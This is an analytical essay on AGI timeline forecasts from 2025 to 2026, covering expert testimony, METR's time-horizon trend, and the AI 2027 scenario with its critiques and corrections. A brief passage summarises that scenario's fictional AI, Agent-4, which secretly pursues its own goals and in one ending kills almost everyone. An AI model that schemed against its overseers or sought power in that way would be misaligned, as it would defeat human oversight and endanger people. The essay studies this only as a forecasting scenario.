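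Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, worried instead that leaders were neglecting AGI. In a post responding to Klein, which Marcus quotes in part, he urged them to treat it as "a real possibility in the near future". Marcus replied that they plainly did, and named Buchanan, Musk and the research centres that the British and American governments had set up. Both men had a point. Some of the people at the top believed in short timelines, but that did not mean those below them had prepared. In August, Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that most members of Congress still lacked the urgency the subject needed.

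The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies behind it, thought preparing for AGI was itself the problem. It called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that will supposedly solve everything can be used to justify any sacrifice today. It gave the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had dismissed the climate damage from data centres by arguing that AI was more likely than people to solve climate change. The institute argued that governments could also use the race to AGI as an excuse to ignore harm from existing AI.

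It compared the mood of 2025 to that of the Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on AI, partly out of fear of Japan, and got very little for it. The comparison is useful as a warning about technology races between countries, but it is weaker as a forecast because the current approach had already produced something people wanted. Roose reported that 400 million people a week were using ChatGPT by March 2025.

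### What the testimony was worth

Most readers of Klein or Roose could not judge the technology themselves, so they had to decide how far to trust people who claimed to be able to. When weighing any witness's claim, it helps to ask how much more likely they would be to make it if it were true than if it were false.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reader gives AGI by 2028 a 10% chance, so it arrives in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds. The head of an AI company, who needs investors, predicts it in 90% of the worlds where it arrives and 60% of those where it doesn't. That makes 90 true predictions and 540 false ones, so a reader who hears the prediction should raise the estimate to 90 out of 630, or about 14%. The estimate rises so little because the prediction is only 1.5 times as likely in worlds where AGI arrives as in worlds where it doesn't.

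Now suppose that an official with nothing to sell makes the same prediction in 60% of the worlds where the claim is true and 20% of the worlds where it is false. That gives 60 true predictions and 180 false ones, so the estimate rises to 25%. The official predicts AGI less often in both groups, but the prediction is stronger evidence because the official is three times as likely to make it when the claim is true.

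Marcus argued that the industry had "a vested interest" in making people believe AGI was imminent, since nothing else could justify the value that investors put on these companies. He also argued that it had fooled many officials who were not technical experts. Roose granted that executives might have reasons to exaggerate. People who benefit from a claim are more likely to make it even when it is false, so their word is weaker evidence, though the claim may still be true.

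Interest does not explain everything, though. AI companies needed investors in 2023 too, and if Klein's sources were only selling something, one has to ask why they had moved their dates from five or fifteen years to two or three. They may have had more to sell by 2025, when the sums were much bigger. They may also have seen something that changed their minds. (Part of the change may be only the passing of time, since Klein did not say when his sources had held the older view.)

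Klein introduced Buchanan as a man whom no AI laboratory was paying. By late 2025 this was no longer a safe description, because Buchanan told Schneider, "as a matter of full disclosure", that he did some advising for Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* also lists him as an adviser to Anthropic, alongside three other Biden officials who had joined the company. Neither source gives the date when his advising began, so Klein's description may well have been accurate in March. Still, when several officials go on to work for the same company, their old colleagues' views are a less independent check on that company's forecasts, even if everyone involved is sincere. (Marcus is not quite a neutral witness either. He has long championed neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit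 rules, and its supporters would gain if investors lost faith in language models.)

Roose's strongest reason for trusting insiders was that they had used more advanced systems than the public had. This is a real advantage, but it may only help with predicting the near future. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and released a version of it in April 2025, so an employee who had used it that winter knew roughly what customers would have in the spring. That is good evidence about the next six months but much weaker evidence about 2027. Insiders' accounts also varied, and some insiders were the source of reports in late 2024 that OpenAI's next large model was disappointing.

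Buchanan had unusual access, but he did not rely on it in his argument. He spoke of lines on a graph and did not claim to have seen alarming test results. When Schneider asked him how the wider world had come to notice AI, he cited published research and the release of GPT-3 in 2020. His forecast was therefore one well-informed person's reading of the public evidence, and anyone who took the headline to mean that officials had secret proof gave it far too much weight.

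People who think AGI is near are more likely to take jobs building it than people who think it is a fantasy, so strong agreement inside the companies partly reflects who applied. Klein's sources were also partly self-selected, because many of them had contacted him, and people who expected AGI to take another fifteen years had no urgent reason to do so.

Many researchers outside the companies did not share Brundage's near-consensus. According to the AI Now Institute, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed nearly 500 AI researchers, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They are also a selected group, since many academics have built careers on other methods. The question was about the method and not the date, so a researcher could have answered "unlikely" and still expected some new method to work by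 2030.

The number of witnesses was probably the most misleading part of the evidence. In the illustration, one company head's view raises the estimate from 10% to 14%. Ten company heads who had each reached their view independently would raise it to about 86%, but if all ten were repeating what one of them had said, it should stay at 14%.

The sources of March 2025 were only partly independent of one another, and some of the links between them are easy to trace. Buchanan told Schneider that probably the strongest technical signal he had seen was the 2020 paper on scaling laws by Amodei and the team that later founded Anthropic. Klein relied on Buchanan and on people in the AI labs. Ten days later Roose cited Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Buchanan, and also quoted Klein's verdict on Deep Research. Amodei's work or statements had influenced at least two of Buchanan, Klein and Roose, so a reader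 who heard about short timelines from all four did not have four independent sources.

The most independent experts Roose cited were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the field, who could interpret the evidence for themselves. But he reported only that they were "saying similar things", without giving their dates. Sullivan deliberately met both the heads of all the leading laboratories and sceptical technologists, investors and academics, and he came away with a much weaker forecast than Klein's or Roose's.

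Buchanan could still have been right, since several people can read the same graph correctly even if the later readings add little to the first. But because they relied on the same graph, the best way to check his forecast was to examine it. The graph was public, unlike an unreleased model or a private conversation in the White House.

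## The argument from trend lines, March 2025

The scaling laws that impressed Buchanan relate computing power to how well a model predicts text, but better prediction doesn't indicate which jobs a model can do. Aschenbrenner had described models' abilities by comparing them to those of preschoolers and high-school students. About two weeks after Klein's interview, METR published a measurement that could replace those comparisons. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured how long skilled people take to do tasks that an AI model completes half the time. That time was about an hour for the best model of early 2025, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

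The trend on METR's benchmark became the main quantitative argument for short timelines. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, an engineer at Google DeepMind called the benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, considered it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable systems.

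### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 computer-scored tasks, nearly all from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take about a second. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing share trades run 30 times faster. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

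METR then timed people on the tasks. Its own staff did the shortest ones, and contractors with about five years' experience on average attempted the longer ones in the same software environment as the AI models. METR recorded the contractors' screens to catch cheating and paid them bonuses for finishing quickly. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. They took a task's length to be the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. They had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. Seven research tasks have no natural finishing point, so Kwa and colleagues set their length at eight hours and counted a model as successful if it matched the average score of people who had spent about that long.

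They then gave the tasks to 13 models released between 2019 and 2025, with about eight attempts at each task. Models succeeded less often on longer tasks, and for each model Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining number, h, is the time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, so h is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time.

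Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a 50% time horizon (h) of 59 minutes, and its fitted curve reached 80% success at about 15 minutes. These two values imply a slope (β) close to 1, so the model should have succeeded on about a third of two-hour tasks and a ninth of eight-hour ones.

Finally, METR plotted each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a line on a logarithmic scale. The doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Growth looked faster in 2024 and early 2025, and METR later said the horizon might have been doubling every four months in that period.

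METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tries to correct a misunderstanding of the term "time horizon". The hours in a two-hour horizon describe how hard a task is, measured by how long it would take a person, and not how long a model works alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The person in this measure is a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project before, and someone who already knows the project would often need much less time.

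### Todd's case for AGI by 2030

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used METR's trend in a longer argument that same month. He defined AGI roughly as AI that matches people at most knowledge work. He thought the company heads were probably too optimistic, but that AGI by 2030 was likely enough to take very seriously. He argued that progress had four drivers, all of which could continue until at least 2028.

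One was pre-training. Todd estimated that developers used about four times as much computing power each year and that better algorithms made it go three times as far, so effective compute grew twelvefold a year, slightly faster than Aschenbrenner's tenfold. At that pace, someone would train a model around 2028 with about 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Training it would cost about $10 billion, which the largest technology companies could pay out of their profits.

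The newest driver of progress was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A model's correct solutions can help train the next model, which eases the shortage of text. On a set of science questions written for people with doctorates, GPT-4 had done barely better than guessing, while o1 scored 70%, about the same as the specialists. Todd noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had probably spent only about $1 million on this stage for its R1 model, so richer companies could try the same thing with a thousand times the budget.

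The third driver was test-time compute. Todd estimated that earlier models could think usefully for about a minute and the new reasoning models for the equivalent of about an hour. Users could also improve accuracy by having a model attempt a problem many times and taking the most common answer. The last driver was agent scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and a memory and lets it revise its plan after each action. Todd considered this the least certain of the four, because there were few good ways to measure it.

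All four drivers need computing power, so a shortage of it would slow them all rather than just one. Todd expected such a shortage, which is why he regarded the years to about 2030 as decisive. The companies were already spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres for their 2028 models. Another tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions, more than their annual profits, and the one after that would cost trillions. AI chips were on course to use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need about 40%. The research workforce could not keep growing at the same rate either.

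Todd concluded that either AI would become good enough by about 2030 to speed up its own development or progress would probably slow a lot, though he allowed for outcomes in between. His argument implies that the chance of AGI arriving in any particular year is highest before about 2030 and lower afterwards. If the decade ends without AGI, anyone who accepted the argument should expect a long wait rather than move the date back by two years.

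Todd also described what he considered the strongest objection to his view, which was that AI might master clear, self-contained tasks and still be poor at vague ones that need a lot of background knowledge and take a long time to judge. His main reply was METR's graph. This is weak evidence against the objection, because METR had deliberately chosen tasks that need little background and that a computer can score. Someone who held the objection would also have predicted a rising line on those tasks.

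### From one hour to one month

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, so a system with that horizon might be able to pick up what an employee learns on the job.

Going from one hour to 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings. At seven months each, that is 52 months from March 2025, or the middle of 2029. At four months each, it is about 30 months, or about September 2027. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. Their estimate is a little later because they started from the fitted line rather than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was above it. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, they gave a 50% chance of reaching 167 hours in 2027 or early 2028.

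The forecast depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. In the paper's example, o1's horizon of 39 minutes implied a month-long horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon had been half as long, that date would have been only 0.6 years later. If each doubling took twice as long, it would have been 4.8 years later.

Later measurements allow a check on both rates. The figures below for o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set of tasks to 228 and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 60 minutes, almost the same as before. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The figure in the last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used new and harder tasks. Both predictions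 start from one hour in March 2025.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Predicted at seven months per doubling | Predicted at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.2 hours | 4.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 3.0 hours | 6.7 hours |
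| Best public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | 7.2 hours | 32 hours |

The slow rate was clearly wrong for this period. Growth from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months is one doubling every 4.2 months, and Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. Todd's rough extrapolation of six hours for the end of 2026 was also far too low.

The November figure falls slightly below the fast prediction, but the change of tasks makes that comparison rough. METR needed new tasks because the best models could do nearly all the old ones. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, since its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR began warning that readings above 16 hours on the old tasks were unreliable. (In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 had been 24 hours. By March she thought her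 forecasts for software looked much too conservative, but the November reading was quite close to that one.)

A month-long horizon is 2.6 doublings away from 27 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, it would arrive around September 2027, the same date that the fast rate gave in March 2025. Even if growth immediately slowed back to seven months per doubling, it would arrive in mid-2028, a year earlier than the date the slow rate first gave.

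### Thin data and coin-flip reliability

In March 2025 the fast rate was based on only six models, and Kwa and colleagues had much less confidence in it than in the seven-month trend. They estimated 104 days per doubling for 2024 models, but in August ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the figure at more like 185 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

The choice of tasks may also have made growth look faster than it was. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of that easy stretch in 2024, when horizons rose from under ten minutes for GPT-4o to 39 minutes for o1. If this fully explained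 the fast growth, growth should have slowed in 2025. It continued at about the same rate for nearly five more doublings, which largely answers the objection.

Any single time horizon estimate is still imprecise. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks that were at least eight hours long, but METR had timed people on only five of them and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. At the fast rate, a factor of 2.3 (1.2 doublings) shifts the projected date of a month-long horizon by about five months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler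 could not test.

A 50% success rate would be too low for an employee. Models' 80% horizons were only about a fifth as long as their 50% horizons, but they had doubled at almost exactly the same rate, every 213 days. A fivefold gap is 2.3 doublings, so models would reach a given horizon at 80% reliability 16 months later at the slow rate, or nine months later at the fast one. The delay is significant, but it is not a reason to think the trend is illusory.

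The reply is less convincing for jobs that need near-perfect reliability. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If the curve fitted to Claude 3.7 Sonnet held at that level, the model would have been 99% reliable only on tasks of about half a minute. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, but has not measured them.

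The failures matter less if someone can spot them. Kwa and colleagues calculated that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged. A company can afford several attempts at that price, but it has to be able to tell which one worked. It usually can when the work is code that has to pass a test, but mistakes in legal advice may not come to light until the client is in court.

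### Other fields, and AGI itself

METR's tasks mostly involve software, unlike most jobs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks, including ones for self-driving and for using ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth from very different starting points, though much of the data was weaker. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

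If the horizon in another field grows at the same rate as in software, that field will reach software's current level later, even if the gap is large now. A horizon a hundred times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at the fast rate. But growth may not be equally fast in every field. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The November 2026 readings do not settle whether other fields are keeping pace, because they are also mostly about software.

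A month-long horizon would also not be AGI. Kwa and colleagues were forecasting only software tasks, though they thought a system that good at software might be quite capable in general. They pointed out that an AGI would have an infinite horizon, since it could do any task a human expert can, however long. A horizon that doubles every few months never becomes infinite. To get a date for AGI from the graph, a forecaster has to choose a task length that counts as AGI or assume that growth will speed up.

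The trend could speed up if AI takes over much of AI research. Kwa and colleagues thought substantial automation of that research was likely once horizons reached tens of hours, as they now have. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that AI may already be doubling the pace of research there. How much more AI can speed up research depends partly on whether it can also do the parts that computers cannot score.

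### Tidy tasks

Todd's imagined opponent would say it can't. Kwa and colleagues tried to test this by scoring their longer tasks for "messiness". They counted how many of 16 awkward features of real work each task had, such as a changing environment or a need to coordinate with others. Each feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, but models had improved just as quickly on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half.

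That is some evidence that the trend extends to real work, but even the messier half of the tasks was fairly tidy. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

METR also tested three models on five real problems from its own code. Contractors took five to 18 times as long to solve them as the staff who maintained the code, and the models did about as well as their horizons predicted only when the length of each problem was measured by the contractors' times. At that ratio, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 corresponded to about three to 12 minutes of an experienced employee's work, and a 27-hour horizon would correspond to about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. The exact ratio deserves little weight because it comes from only five problems.

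In November 2026 METR included tasks that need judgement. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on work that is hard to score but still did poorly on some of it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is an ordinary part of AI research, so the models' failure to do it counts against the idea that a long time horizon on checkable tasks is enough to automate the field.

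A day after METR's report, the writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the two companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had estimated these horizons from the models' scores on a general index of AI ability, so part of the gap may come from that conversion. Some of the companies' tasks may also be impossible for anyone, and if more than a fifth were, no model could reach 80% overall. METR had checked that people could do every task in its original set.

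Unfamiliarity with a project could also explain part of the gap, since METR's contractors took much longer than its staff. But a fixed disadvantage of that kind would leave the two lines rising at the same rate, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but if the difference in growth rates persists, METR's doubling time will be a poor guide to when AI can do a month of real work.

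## The AI 2027 scenario and automated AI research, April to July 2025

Even at its fast rate, METR's trend only reaches AI that can do software tasks that take a person a month by late 2027, which is well short of AGI. People who expected AGI that year needed a reason to think progress would speed up, and they usually argued that AI companies would use AI to do AI research. Better models would speed up research, which would then produce even better models. If this effect was strong enough, it would cause an intelligence explosion, with years of ordinary progress happening in a few months.

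Aschenbrenner had argued along these lines in 2024. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, turned the argument into an almost month-by-month story with numbers and research supplements. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. He had written a shorter scenario in 2021 that got many things wrong but correctly predicted models that reason in steps and sweeping controls on chip exports. Eli Lifland, who ranked first on a forecasting leaderboard run by the research organisation RAND, worked on *AI 2027* with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

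### The progress multiplier

Kokotajlo and colleagues express AI's effect on research as a number they call the AI R&D progress multiplier. A company with a multiplier of 1.5 makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The measure includes the time experiments take to run, so a company whose staff write code 50% faster would have a multiplier well below 1.5. The multiplier counts only progress from better algorithms, which they thought supplied about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal pace in the scenario.

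Suppose a company's multiplier is 1 for four months, 2 for the next four and 5 for the last four. Over the year, the company makes 4 + 8 + 20 = 32 months of ordinary progress in algorithms. Its computing power grows by only 12 months' worth, so if algorithms and computing power each account for half of overall progress, the company makes 22 months of progress overall.

In that example the multiplier rises on fixed dates, but in a feedback loop it would rise as research progresses. Suppose it reaches 2 after four months' worth of progress and 5 after another eight months' worth. At double speed, those eight take four months, so the year goes as before. But if the second stage needs 24 months' worth of progress, the multiplier stays at 2 for the rest of the year and the company finishes with only 20 months of algorithmic progress. So the argument depends on whether AI speeds up research faster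 than the remaining problems get harder.

A high multiplier also can't last long if little is left to discover. *AI 2027* gives the example of a field in which human researchers would run out of improvements after five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, AI would run out in 18 to 37 days.

### The story

The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and builds its models mainly to speed up its own research.

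| Date in the story | What happens | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain uses Agent-1, which codes well but is bad at long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as top experts at research engineering and never stops training | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful | 10 |
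| August 2027 | The White House realises that AI now dominates AI research | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence arrives, if OpenBrain has not slowed down | Not stated in the story |

If each multiplier holds until the next one, the scenario fits about 22 years of ordinary algorithmic progress into 2027, three-quarters of it in the last four months. Almost everything in the story therefore depends on a part of the forecast that had no direct evidence in 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues said their forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026, because until then they had mostly extended existing trends.

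China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, which makes OpenBrain reluctant to pause. In September its safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working towards its own goals. A committee of company and government representatives then decides whether to continue. In one ending it continues, and by 2030 the AI has killed almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months, adopts a safer design and keeps its AI under control. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode on the scenario, that he and his co-authors had worried a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were.

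### The year in the title

AI 2027 places AGI in the year its authors considered the single most likely, but their medians were later. Lifland told AXRP that the story's timing roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in 2024, and that his median had moved to 2028 by publication. They kept the earlier year partly because changing it would have meant a lot of work. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder, which the story reaches in March 2027, was 2030.

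They disclosed this, but not where most people would notice it. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and the supplements listed the medians. But the website called the scenario "our best guess" and had 2027 in its name. They did not add a front-page note explaining the difference between the most likely year and the medians until November 2025.

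In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo, and the transcript was headlined "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) is an edited version of the conversation. Kokotajlo's median forecast was already 2028. Lifland admitted to AXRP that the scenario's name had helped fix people's attention on 2027 more than the team had expected.

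### Two ways to date a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the leading company would have a superhuman coder, defined as an AI that does the coding involved in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The company also had to be able to run 30 copies of the AI per engineer with 5% of its computing power.

Their simpler method extends METR's trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, assuming that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten working years on tasks like METR's, partly because real work is much messier. Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough.

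Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes 16.3 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, that takes about six years, ending in spring 2031. But Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth was faster than exponential, and in those runs of the model each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The same 16.3 doublings then take 37 months, ending in spring 2028. Jurkovic's lower target is reached in late 2028 with steady doublings and in summer 2027 with accelerating ones. These dates come from central values alone. The full simulation also included AI speeding up research along the way, and its median was 2027 for both forecasters.

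Lifland had more trust in the second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which the best model scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when a model would reach 1.5, which they took to be about what the best human could score in eight hours. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores pointed to 2026, but for the simulation they used wider ranges based on their own judgement. They then listed the abilities such a model would still lack and estimated how many months each would take to develop at the 2024 pace of progress. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same.

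| What is still missing | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling much longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Managing several linked projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
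| Sum of these medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch was more optimistic than the others about longer tasks, the one gap that METR's trend measures directly, and more pessimistic about everything else. Its forecasters pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts did so about three times. An agent that depends on constant scoring may do badly on a real project, which seldom has a score to check. FutureSearch added in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that a team of agents must also decide which approach to try first, who does what and how to combine the results.

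Jurkovic's median forecast was 2028, Lifland's 2030 and FutureSearch's 2033, after allowing for factors outside the models, such as politics and the economy. They accepted the same trend and used much the same framework, but their medians differed by five years, mostly because they disagreed about abilities that nobody had measured.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Comments on AI 2027* thought the whole approach was unreliable, because people have usually discovered new gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. Someone replied that in the past it had usually been clearer that passing a test would leave AI nowhere near AGI, but agreed that chess was a warning, since people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play it well. The row for "anything overlooked" is meant to address this problem, but Lifland's 5.5 months is a guess about what he had failed to think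 of, and a forecaster who has missed something important will probably guess too low.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, wrote that everyone agreed it was of high quality. Its most striking point was that the model's accelerating curve makes the time horizon infinite around the end of 2028, whatever it was at the start. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, any number of doublings together take less than 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. AI that could manage 15-nanosecond tasks in March 2025 would reach an infinite time horizon at the same time as AI that could manage 15-minute ones.

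Lifland replied in late 2025 with the detailed *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. He argued that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, then less capable AI should also start with a longer doubling time, which pushes the whole curve later. This answers the nanosecond example well. The larger problem remains that the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends entirely on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction in each later one, and the 10% was a guess. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite in 2032 instead of 2028.

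titotal also objected that there was little reason to expect this acceleration at all. Lifland conceded that METR's faster readings for 2024 and 2025 were not strong evidence of it, and that the team's thinking had been underdeveloped when it published. He relied on two other arguments. One was Kwa and colleagues' point that steady doubling never reaches the infinite horizon an AGI would have. The other was that long tasks rely heavily on planning and on noticing mistakes, skills that transfer from one task to another, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two. After thinking about it more, he would have given acceleration a higher chance than 45%.

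Those are reasonable grounds for expecting growth to accelerate at some point, but they do little to show that it had begun accelerating by 2025, when horizons were still about an hour. Lifland's intuition was that the effect would become substantial for tasks lasting weeks or months, and he agreed that the curve was too aggressive for shorter ones. METR's later measurements have not settled the question. Horizons took 20 months to grow from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours, compared with 21 months under a steady 4.5-month doubling and 18 under the accelerating curve.

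### Errors and corrections

titotal tested the model by running it backwards. It implied that a few years earlier the progress multiplier had been below 1, as if AI had been slowing research down. This came from a bug. Lifland had meant the speed-up from AI, the part of the multiplier above 1, to grow by a constant percentage, but the code applied that growth to the whole multiplier. Halfway between a multiplier of 1.1 and one of 8.5, the model used 3.06 when it should have used 1.87. Fixing this moved the median for a superhuman coder back by about nine months.

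Another reader, Peter Johnson, had already prompted changes in May. The largest better accounted for diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the time-horizon method's forecast. Together, the corrections moved that method's median, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid each critic $500.

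A widely seen graph on the website was also wrong. It showed METR's data with a curve rising steeply to a superhuman coder in March 2027, and readers naturally took the curve for the forecasting model's output. In December 2025 the team replaced the graph, citing "a mistake in how the original curve was generated". The new version includes an actual run of the model, which the original did not. This error was arguably more serious than the bug, because far more people look at a graph than read code, and anyone who checked whether new AI models fell on the curve was not testing the forecast.

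In the reply to titotal, the team called such corrections normal for a young field. They probably are, and it was unusually willing to publish its code and pay people to find faults in it. But changes to the model moved the median by 27 months without any new data about AI. Anyone using the April forecast should have treated its date as uncertain by at least that much, on top of the wide ranges it already gave. That same December, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which would have been more useful in April.

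titotal concluded that people should not base life decisions on models with so little support. The team replied that they have to base them on something. Someone choosing whether to go to law school has to make some assumption about when AGI will arrive, and ignoring the question amounts to assuming that it is far away. *The practical value of flawed models*, a defence by another writer, adds that titotal was criticising the few people who might be reacting too strongly to AI when the vast majority were hardly reacting at all.

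Both replies are good reasons to think about AGI, but neither makes 2027 more likely. The model is best understood as a careful record of what Lifland and Jurkovic believed and why. Someone who already trusts their judgement should not count its output as a second piece of evidence. (The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced it at the end of the year and gave later dates.)

### From coder to superintelligence

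In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027 and estimated how long three further steps would take. The first was AI that could do the whole job of the best human researcher, not just the coding, and do it faster. The second was AI vastly better than any human at AI research, and the third was superintelligence, vastly better than people at every cognitive task. For each step, they estimated how long human researchers would need with no help from AI and no increase in computing power, then how much AI would shorten that time.

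| Step | Time with human researchers only | Multiplier, from start to end | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | About 4 months |
| To a vastly superhuman researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | About 4 months |
| To superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | About 2 months |

Each step needs about five times as much work as the one before, and AI finishes it in a few months only because the multiplier rises just as quickly. If the multiplier stayed at 25, the second step would take nine months and the third nearly four years, and superintelligence would arrive in about 2032. The median date for superintelligence was April 2028, four months later than in the story, but the 80% interval reflected this uncertainty and ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

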